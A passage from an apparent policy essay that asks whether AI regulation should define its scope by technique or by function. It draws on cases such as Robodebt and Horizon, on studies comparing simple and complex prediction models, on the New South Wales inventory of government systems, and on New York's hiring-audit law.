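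Scope clauses based on technique or on function would both have covered this model, since it learned from data and helped officials decide about benefits. But learning may not have caused the discrimination. Somebody chose to give the model nationality as an input, and a hand-written rule that added points for foreign citizenship would have been just as discriminatory. Learning makes a difference once an agency removes nationality, because a model can learn to use a substitute, such as postcode, that nobody intended.

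The office's parent organisation, the tax authority, also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, a tool that requires no technology beyond a database. The regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over the list, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), compared with €2.75 million over the benefits data.

### Horizon and the limit of function tests

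The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded sales and cash deliveries, and calculated how much money a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, to make up the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

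Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, sometimes reported shortfalls of money that had never existed. In 2015, for example, a user at a branch in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 when the screen appeared to freeze. The user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. By then courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving its figures, and in 2024 Parliament quashed convictions by statute.

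No technique test would cover Horizon, and most function tests probably wouldn't either. The AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, and Horizon's purpose was bookkeeping. A test based on actual use comes closer, because its figures guided decisions to end contracts and prosecute people. But ending a contract with a self-employed sub-postmaster may not be an employment decision, and prosecution isn't on Colorado's list of covered decisions. A clause broad enough to cover Horizon would also cover almost every cash register and ledger whose totals might support an accusation.

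Rules on evidence and disclosure were better suited to preventing the convictions. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had no access to the records they needed to show this. Requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults and prove that the computer's figures were reliable would protect defendants without anyone having to classify the software.

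| System | Technique test | Function test |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Outside | Inside, unless an officer's role or a fraud exclusion removes it |
| MiDAS | Probably outside | Inside, unless a fraud exclusion removes it |
| Arkansas care hours | Disputed | Inside |
| England's 2020 grades | Disputed in the EU, probably inside in the US | Inside |
| NSW garnishee orders | Outside, apart from the safeguard | Outside if the law lists areas and omits fines |
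| Dutch risk model | Inside | Inside |
| Horizon | Outside | Probably outside |

### Why the cases can't be counted up

A machine-learning model clearly caused some of the harm in only one of these seven cases. This doesn't show that simple software is more dangerous, because case reports leave out the systems that worked. Suppose a country has 10,000 simple systems and 500 learned ones, and that eight of the simple systems and two of the learned ones cause scandals. Four out of five scandals would then involve simple software, but a learned system would be five times as likely to cause one (0.4 percent against 0.08 percent).

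Simple systems have also had more time to fail, and their failures take years to become public. The final settlement over Robodebt came eleven years after the first pilots. Post Office branches had used Horizon for about two decades when the High Court ruled. A neural network that a benefits agency installed in 2024 could be doing similar damage now without appearing in any official inquiry until the 2030s.

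Simple errors may also be easier to prove. Amato's lawyers could show that the figure of $949.05 a fortnight was wrong by comparing it with what she had actually earned. A claimant with a 45 percent risk score can't disprove it in the same way, because one person's case can't show that a probability is wrong. Disputes over scores such as COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, have relied on statistics about thousands of people. Harm from learned systems may therefore be under-reported. Private companies are probably under-represented as well, since most of these cases come from official inquiries and state audits, which examine government bodies.

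The cases show that software this simple can do serious harm. A law that exempts it because of its technique would exclude at least one program that wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

### Would an AI law have stopped them?

A defender of technique tests could accept all of this but argue that these were failures of law and administration. Robodebt was already illegal, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The cabinet proposal then omitted averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. An agency willing to do that might have treated an AI statute the same way.

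The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) strengthens this objection. It found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. It also found that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated Robodebt in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. Robodebt therefore had outside oversight more than two years before it ended, but the oversight failed because it relied on what the department chose to disclose. A regulator reading the department's self-assessment under an AI act could have made the same mistake.

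Australian officials have also miscalculated benefits without a scheme like Robodebt. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes *income apportionment*, in which officials spread earnings across two or more payment fortnights when they weren't sure when someone had earned the money. The agency had misread social security law, which didn't permit this either.

Automation made it possible to apply a bad policy on this scale. Staff who reviewed 20,000 files a year and telephoned employers could not have pursued hundreds of thousands of people on the basis of averages, and the savings the government expected depended on removing those staff. The royal commission called the automation "a massive systemic failure". InnovationAus quotes that phrase but complains that the commissioner still paid too little attention to how technology and organisations interact.

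Her recommendations don't mention AI or machine learning. She asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and publication of "business rules and algorithms" so that independent experts could examine them. She also proposed a body to audit automated decision systems. The government agreed to consider both proposals, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

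Some of these duties would probably have helped more than others. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated a debt. If they had shown the averaged income for each fortnight, many people would have seen that they were being charged for wages they never received, and it would have been much harder to mislead the Ombudsman about the method. An explanation would not have helped Amato in 2018, because the letters went to the wrong house. Australia's new disclosure rule would have helped very little, because a few sentences in a privacy policy would not have revealed the averaging.

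Covering a program like Robodebt would be worthwhile even if the law had a high chance of failing to prevent the harm. The 2026 compensation is about €260 million, at about €0.55 to the Australian dollar. The highest estimate of compliance costs in the debate over the EU's draft was €400,000 per program, so the same sum would cover about 650 programs. If a law had even a one-in-ten chance of preventing such a scheme, it would justify that expense for 65 programs, before counting the distress or the deaths. Most simple programs could never do so much damage, which is a reason to vary the duties with the size of the possible harm.

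Whether human review, the remedy most of these laws favour, would have helped depends on the evidence the reviewer examined. When Amato complained in February 2019, an officer did a quality check and found that the department had used the wrong start date. The officer cut her debt to $2,504.42 but kept the averaged income. Colorado's definition of meaningful review is stricter because it requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence available. The department did not write to the café and her bank for records until July 2019, a month after she sued, and the café replied within a week.

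## Experiments comparing simple and complex models

Robodebt and the Dutch risk model did different jobs under different laws, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the task. An experiment can, by giving several models the same task and scoring them on the same people. Researchers have done this for arrests, family life, health care and lending. Some call a model "simple" because it uses fewer facts about each person, and others because it combines the facts with a simpler formula, but only changing the formula changes the technique.

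### Predicting arrests from two facts

COMPAS is commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how defendants answer 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

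Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with untrained people and with very small models. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving age, sex, the current charge and past offences. Participants guessed whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and found out after each guess whether they were right. They were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS 65 percent. A logistic regression using the same seven facts scored 66.6 percent, and one using only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. None of these scores is impressive, because about 48 percent of the defendants reoffended and always answering "no" would have been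 right 52 percent of the time.

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers describe a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, made the same point in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They added that the descriptions contained only facts known to predict crime, whereas a judge has to read through a great deal of irrelevant material, and that the feedback trained the participants as they went along. They also argued that Dressel and Farid played down COMPAS's lead over the participants, which was statistically significant and, at three percentage points, would amount to 30,000 predictions over a million defendants.

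In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested some of these complaints with 645 participants and four sets of records. They replicated the original result on the same data, where people who got feedback were 64 percent accurate, COMPAS 65 percent and a logistic regression 68 percent. On violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11 percent of defendants, COMPAS and the regression were both 89 percent accurate, while people were 83 percent accurate with feedback and 60 percent without it.

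A model could also score 89 percent on those records by predicting that nobody would be violent, so Lin and colleagues looked at rankings too. In one state's records, the half of the defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, which is barely better than chance. The riskiest half included 74 percent of them when ranked by the LSI-R, a widely used checklist, and 80 percent when ranked by the regression. Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested the new results.

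That dispute was mostly about how people compare with software, and the two papers agree about simple and complex models. In each of these comparisons, a small regression did at least as well as the commercial tool, perhaps partly because it was trained on local records. But this is weak evidence about technique, because COMPAS may be a simple model itself. Its formula is secret, and *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders don't know whether it is a linear regression or something more elaborate. If the law depended on technique, a defendant who wanted to rely on it would need the company's help to find out whether it applied.

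The two-fact regression was no fairer than COMPAS either. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants (*Algorithmic fairness* summarises the analysis). The regression had almost the same bias. Holsinger and colleagues explain why such a pattern can be unavoidable. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 defendants, and police later rearrest 50 people in the first and 30 in the second. In both groups, a score flags 60 percent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags are rearrested. The score therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested, compared with 12 of the 70 in the second.

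first group: 50 flags, 20 of them wrong, among 50 people with no new arrest = 40 percent

second group: 30 flags, 12 of them wrong, among 70 people with no new arrest = 17 percent

The score is equally reliable for both groups, yet a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The calculation doesn't depend on how the score was produced, so the same disparity would arise with a neural network, a regression or a paper checklist.

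### Grades, evictions and births

The 2017 Fragile Families Challenge gave complex methods a much better chance to win. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been held back. The simple competitor was a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

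The organisers scored each entry with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors / the squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 0 means the model was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it was perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The four-variable regression was only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the teams. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a later reanalysis, objects that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes when some are much rarer than others. In the training data, for instance, 6 percent of families had been evicted and 21 percent had experienced a layoff.

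Those six outcomes could have been unrepresentative. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. They compared the results with a regression that used a single, automatically selected predictor. The median gain in R² from the additional modelling was 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth. For 31 percent of outcomes, the single-predictor regression was more accurate.

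A child's height at 15 was only an apparent exception, because the complex model had a useful fact that the simple one lacked. The best model scored 0.62, while a regression on the child's sex scored 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine to the regression, it also scored 0.62.

Cantrell and colleagues left out language models and some other new methods, and they expect that flexible models may gain more from large government registers than from a survey of a few thousand families. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 contest that covers part of this gap. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey, and a smaller group had records on the whole population, with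 about 4 million people to train on.

The contest used a score called F1, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted births that happened) with *recall* (the share of births that the model predicted). For the best model on the population records, precision was 0.55 and recall 0.64:

F1 = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) = 0.59

That model was a set of boosted decision trees, an established method that combines many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57. A small logistic regression on facts such as age, education and existing children appeared to do much worse, scoring 0.19.

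Much of that gap may come from the scoring. The regression predicted a birth only when it gave a probability above 0.5. Since 15 percent of people had a child, a model that gave conservative probabilities would rarely exceed that threshold and would miss most births, even if it ranked people sensibly. Several teams had adjusted their cut-offs to raise their F1. The survey half of the contest had a stronger simple model, a regression that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. It scored 0.64, against 0.76 for the winner, and only 38 percent of the entries beat it.

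The newest techniques didn't beat older machine learning in this contest, but the winning model was still too large for anyone to recompute by hand. An agency could fairly cite the result as a reason to doubt a salesperson who says that a language model will be much better, but not as evidence that a 17-variable regression is as good as anything else.

### Language models on forms and on essays

Other studies have tested language models as forecasters. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well four models could predict people's life satisfaction from survey answers, using data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Ordinary regressions were more accurate, and the language models were least accurate for the least satisfied people. Those models, such as GPT-4o mini, are well out of date. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely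 Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (September 2026) set the same kind of task for six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their predictions roughly reflected which kinds of people are happier, but made individuals look more alike than they are. This kind of error is bad for an agency trying to find the people in most trouble.

The newer models received only a person's profile and one question, with no training on other people's answers, and at least three of them ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A regression learns from thousands of people's answers to the same survey. The test is therefore a poor guide to what language models can do at their best, though it may resemble how a small office would use one.

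In lending, *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) found logistic regression more accurate and robust than generative models, which were slightly better on fairness. Older complex models have done better against simple ones. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews decades of credit-scoring research, including a 1996 study in which neural networks modestly but systematically outperformed linear scorecards.

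Some evidence also supports the language models. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, argue that conventional statistics discard the order of events in a life. They turned each event into a sentence and trained a model with 24 billion parameters on these sentences, across 18 kinds of task. Another study, *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Its predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or experts' assessments. A regression can't use an essay until someone converts it into numbers.

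A benefits file contains some facts that are already columns in a table, such as income and late reports, and others in prose. These results suggest, as a rough rule, that complexity tends to add little when the facts are in a table and more when they are in prose.

The credit study recommends using a language model to read loan applications and letters and a logistic regression to score what it extracts. A bank could disclose every weight in the regression and still be unable to explain why the language model had read a customer's letter as a sign of unstable income. A regulator who looked only at the regression would mistake the whole system for a simple statistical model.

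### The wrong target

Some American health systems use software to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients it scored the same. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program predicted health care costs, which its designers treated as a measure of illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

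Any technique can make this mistake. Suppose two patients have the same three chronic diseases. One sees doctors regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $5,000. The programme takes everyone whose expected cost is above $7,000. A clerk following a written rule to admit anyone whose bills passed $7,000 last year would admit only the first patient. A neural network that predicted costs perfectly would do the same, so better predictions of cost wouldn't help the second patient.

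Extra inputs can even make matters worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. The extra inputs improved the larger model's predictions of cost, but cost was the wrong target. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

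They prove a general condition for when to leave a fact out, and illustrate it with arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little to do with how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because heavy patrols make each crime more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained to predict arrests will still rate that person as the higher risk, since the police are more likely to arrest them again. The agency can fix this without changing the technique, by dropping neighbourhood from the model or, better, by finding a measure of what it really wants to know.

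### When the technique does change who pays

The best evidence against treating all techniques alike comes from a study of mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US home loans with both logistic regression and machine learning, then estimated what lenders would charge under each. They changed the technique while keeping the task and data fixed, which most of the other studies don't quite do. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it, and the gap in estimated interest rates between groups grew.

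The paper considers two explanations. A flexible model might infer a borrower's race from other facts, even if the lender leaves race out. Or it might simply fit the real pattern of risk more closely, in a way that happens to favour one group. The paper attributes most of the change to the closer fit. An invented case with two groups of 60 borrowers, and a model that uses only the size of the loan compared with income, shows how this works.

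| Loan size | Actual default rate | Straight-line model predicts | Flexible model predicts | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 2% | 15 | 25 |
| Medium | 3% | 5% | 3% | 30 | 10 |
| Large | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15 | 25 |

The straight-line model predicts an average default rate of 5 percent for both groups. The flexible model predicts 4.5 percent for group A and 5.5 percent for group B. All its predictions are correct, and it has no data on group membership. Group B pays more under the flexible model because, under the straight-line model, people with medium loans, most of whom are in group A, were overcharged and everyone else was undercharged.

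It is hard to say whether this is unfair. A lender could say that the new prices finally match the risk, and a borrower in group B could say that the risk itself reflects past discrimination. In a summary for VoxEU, the authors write that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to lend at all, while the unequal effects appeared in interest rates. Simple techniques can also be flexible. An analyst could reproduce the flexible model's predictions exactly by giving each loan size its own weight in a logistic regression.

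### What equal accuracy means for a scope clause

Nearly all the models in these experiments learned from data, including the two-fact regression, so the experiments provide little evidence about the boundary between learned software and hand-written rules. The LSI-R is the closest to hand-written rules, since staff score it as a checklist. It ranked defendants a little less accurately than a regression and much more accurately than untrained people.

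These experiments are more useful as evidence against a different exemption, the one for simple models. Banks hope that the European Commission's guidelines exclude logistic regression, and Schuett suggested that a simple statistical approach to recruiting carries less risk. But a regression on age and past convictions sorted defendants about as accurately as COMPAS, with nearly the same bias. If a court replaced COMPAS with that regression, the same sort of people would get wrong scores, and an exemption for simple models would remove their protection.

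The mortgage study complicates a test based only on function. A lender that moves from regression to machine learning still performs the same function, so its obligations would not change under such a test, even though some customers' rates will rise. Requiring lenders to compare results across groups whenever the model changes would reveal this. The requirement would also cover a new regression weight or an edited rule, so it would not need a definition of AI.

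Whether an agency must check a program's target should also depend on the program's function. Any program that selects people measures something, and the agency should be able to explain why that is the right thing to measure. Training-data checks that apply only to learned systems would miss the clerk's $7,000 rule.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to find out whether a complex model beats a simple one in their own setting, and whether the gain justifies the money and effort needed to build, test and understand it. This suggests a duty that depends on technique, since a law could require an agency to run that comparison before it adopts a neural network. The comparison would take little work because fitting a small regression to data the agency already has takes an afternoon.

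Two equally accurate models can still pose different risks. R² and F1 scores don't measure whether anyone can explain a decision to the person it concerns, so these studies don't address the argument from opacity. They also didn't measure how much officials trusted the output, or what happens when one supplier sells the same model to every agency in a country.

Having a variety of models may not protect somebody whom one of them misjudges. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the size of an error depended heavily on the family and only weakly on the technique. In the Dutch contest, the five best models all missed the same 21 percent of the people who had a child. Somebody whose life doesn't follow the usual pattern may get the same wrong answer from every supplier, and would need an official who is willing to look at other evidence.

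## Counts of what the two tests catch in practice

Reports of harm cover systems that failed, and experiments cover models that researchers chose to test, so neither shows how many ordinary systems a scope clause misses. Finding that out requires a list of systems, including ones that have never been in the news, and a check of the clause against each. The best list so far comes from New South Wales, where the Ombudsman who had investigated the garnishee orders commissioned an inventory of automated systems across the state's government. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) used it to check how well a definition of AI picks out risky software.

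### An inventory of 163 systems

University researchers surveyed every state department, agency and local council about systems that fully or partly automated decisions affecting the public, including traditional programs as well as machine learning. In early 2024 the Ombudsman's office checked and extended the answers, producing a list of 266 named systems with short descriptions. Bello y Villarino and colleagues removed the councils' systems and any that agencies had retired or were only planning, which left 163. A similar British register, which the Public Law Project compiles without a public agency's cooperation, had 55 systems.

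For technique, the study used the EU's definition of AI and the European Commission's guidelines, which exclude rule-based systems. For risk, it used the state's own AI Assessment Framework, which agencies have had to follow since March 2022. The framework gives officials six questions to ask about a system:

- Does it make or directly influence an administrative decision?
- Does it trigger a real-world action with more than a negligible effect?
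- Does it act without a person starting it?
- Did its developers train it on sensitive information, or can it reveal any?
- Could it harm somebody if it failed or if people misused it?
- Does it produce decisions that people can't explain?

A single "yes" makes the risk potentially elevated, and the agency must then assess the system in detail. If the risk is still high after the agency has done what it can, it must consult a review committee, which can only give advice. These rules apply only to AI, but Bello y Villarino and colleagues applied the risk questions to every system on the list, AI or not.

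One researcher did the main coding. He or she rated all the systems on one measure at a time and left weeks between rounds, so that a rating for risk would be less likely to influence the rating for AI. For 50 systems, the descriptions did not support a clear answer on both measures. The other 113 came out like this:

| | AI under the EU definition | Not AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 20 | 29 | 49 |
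| No elevated risk | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 63 | 113 |
| Share with elevated risk | 40% | 46% | 43% |

Of the 49 risky systems in the study, 29 (59 percent) were not AI, so the state's framework would not require anyone to assess them.

The share of risky systems was slightly lower among AI systems than among the rest, so AI status was not a good sign of risk among these systems. Of the 113 systems, 49 were risky, so a random selection of 50 would include about 22 risky ones on average (50 × 49 / 113). The 50 AI systems included 20.

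More than 20 systems in the dataset had descriptions such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees". The prison service uses a partly automated decision tree to classify inmates. The state's pathology service runs clinical orders and bills through a fixed sequence of rules to find anomalies. The births registry's software can register a baby without an official's involvement if the parents' form passes every rule. Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that agencies may have built and monitored all of these systems with great care, and that a person makes the final decision in most of the systems they studied. Still, an error in the prison service's decision tree could put somebody in the wrong kind of prison. The hand-written version of the benefits software would be in the same cell of the table as these systems.

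### How far to trust the figures

A second person rated the risk of 34 randomly chosen systems and agreed with the main coder on 18 of them, or 53 percent. This is weak agreement, since two people guessing at random among "yes", "no" and "could not tell" would agree about a third of the time. Most of the disagreements were mild, as one of the two had answered "could not tell" in 12 of the 16.

They flatly contradicted each other on four systems. The second coder saw elevated risk in three chatbots where the main coder saw none. The main coder saw it in a program that refunds motorists' road tolls, and the second coder didn't. Suppose the second coder was right about all four, that the three chatbots counted as AI and that the refund program did not. The shares would then be:

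AI systems: 23 / 50 = 46 percent

other systems: 28 / 63 = 44 percent

Changing four answers would therefore reverse the order. Only about a fifth of the systems had a second opinion on risk, and none had one on whether they were AI. Even with perfect coding, a gap of six percentage points between groups this small could easily be chance. The study gives no good reason to think that simple government software is riskier than AI. It does suggest that if AI is riskier, the difference is too small for AI status to work as a filter.

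The finding that many risky systems are not AI is more robust. If the main coder had wrongly marked ten of the 29 as risky, 19 of the remaining 39 risky systems would still fall outside the definition. A court ruling on logistic regression might not change the finding much either. On the study's interpretation, the Commission's guidelines are aimed at software that goes beyond traditional techniques like regression, so a broader ruling could bring some systems within the definition, but those that run on hand-written rules would remain outside it.

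How the researchers collected the list also affects the comparison. Every system on it helps with decisions about the public, so all of them had already passed a rough function test. The results therefore don't cover AI that summarises meetings or software that orders stationery. Agencies may also have forgotten their most trivial programs when they filled in the survey, which would make simple systems look riskier than they generally are.

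The Ombudsman has no authority over the police, so the count excludes their systems. Police forces use some of the most sensitive AI, such as face recognition, and including them might have raised the share of risky AI systems. The count also excludes private companies. The data are from early 2024, and nobody has repeated the count since, though agencies have probably added many systems based on large language models.

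The strongest objection from a defender of technique tests is that the coders judged risk from what a system was for and how it worked, not from anything that had gone wrong. Those judgments are mostly evidence of how much harm a mistake would do, and only weak evidence of how often mistakes happen. If AI systems fail more often than rule-based ones doing equally sensitive work, this study would not detect it. The framework's questions partly address this objection, since the ones about acting alone, training data and unexplainable decisions should all make a "yes" more likely for AI systems, yet the AI systems did not stand out.

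The yardstick is itself a kind of function test, so the study can show how much two function tests disagree, but not whether function tests find the right systems. The main coder also rated each system against the EU's list of high-risk uses, ignoring whether the system was AI, and could give a clear answer on both risk measures for 104 systems.

| | Elevated risk in New South Wales | Not elevated |
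|---|---|---|
| High-risk in the EU | 25 | 10 |
| Not high-risk in the EU | 18 | 51 |

The EU's list and the state's questions agree on 76 systems, or 73 percent. The EU's list misses 18 of the 43 systems that are risky under the state's questions (42 percent), while the state's questions miss 10 of the 35 that are risky under the EU's list (29 percent). A legislature that drops the technique test still has to decide which uses matter, and its choice can leave out a large share of the systems that others consider risky. The definition of AI did worse than either, missing 59 percent of the systems that are risky under the state's questions, though that figure comes from a slightly different set of systems.

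The state's framework may cover more in practice than the study's count implies. Its description of AI is looser than the EU's, and officials are supposed to apply the framework when they are in doubt. But they also have an incentive not to call a system AI, because doing so brings them extra work and possibly outside scrutiny. Bello y Villarino and colleagues add that a supplier can introduce AI into a simple system through a routine update, and that the official who approves the update may not realise the system needs a new assessment.

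### New York City's two attempts

The Australian researchers who applied the definitions had nothing to gain from the answer. Companies can gain from deciding that a law doesn't cover them, and New York City has the longest record of what happens when they make that decision themselves.

The city's first attempt, the 2017 task force on its own software, stalled over whether spreadsheet formulas counted. The New South Wales survey avoided this problem by asking for everything and leaving the definitions until later. That was easier there because being listed brought no new duties.

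New York City's agencies now report their algorithmic tools every year under a separate law, and the March 2026 report listed a record number, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the record could mean that agencies use more tools or have become better at reporting them.

In 2020 the city turned to private employers. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

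The law's function test is simple because the meaning of hiring is clear. The other two parts of the definition are harder to apply. The technique list covers computation derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The influence test requires the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

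An employer can easily cross that line. In a hypothetical case, a firm gives applicants a score out of 100 from a machine-learning tool, another for an interview and another for experience, and hires whoever has the highest weighted total.

| | Tool | Interview | Experience | Total at 40/30/30 | Total at 30/35/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 69 |
| Applicant B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 66 | 67 |

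The firm needs an audit with the first set of weights, because the tool counts for more than anything else, but not with the second. Applicant A gets the job both times, and only because of the tool, since B did better on everything else. An outsider who knew which software the firm used couldn't tell whether the law applied without also knowing the weights.

*Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use the same product and have different duties. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. It also describes state bills that would close this loophole.

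### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers' websites, looking for bias audits and notices to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

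The researchers call this *null compliance*, meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law. An employer may have published nothing because it has no tool that the law covers, or because it has one but has never heard of the law. It may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is outside the definition. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have received the audit and decided to keep it private. Or it may have complied in a way the students couldn't see, for instance by emailing the notice to applicants or posting the audit on a page that was hard to find. Only some of these possibilities are violations.

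The students' results don show how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from them. If the law covers 20, including the 18 that published, compliance is 90 percent. If it covers 200, including those 18, compliance is 9 percent.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, but the study didn't record which part of the definition they relied on. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, because of the law. This is a rare documented case of the avoidance that critics of narrow definitions predicted, although the company avoided the law by not using the tools in the city rather than by switching to an exempt technique.

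Some employers seem to have misread the test of influence. In a few of the statements that students took for notices, companies said they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. The law may not have applied to that employer, so even the 18 published audits are not an exact count of employers within the definition.

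The sample was far from random. Most of the employers had hired Cornell students, so it leans towards professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. A longer search had a similar result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies had an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent of them used software to track applicants. The number of violations can't be calculated from this gap, because the law doesn't cover programs that only store CVs and schedule interviews.

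### Why an employer might keep an audit private

The audits compare groups with an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Gerchick and colleagues give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. But publishing it could invite a lawsuit. The city's fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and *Null Compliance* notes that a federal discrimination case can cost much more.

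Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began. The public record is consistent with companies hiding bad results, but none of this proves that they are. Employers with fair tools might simply be more willing to have audits done.

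### The state checks the city's enforcement

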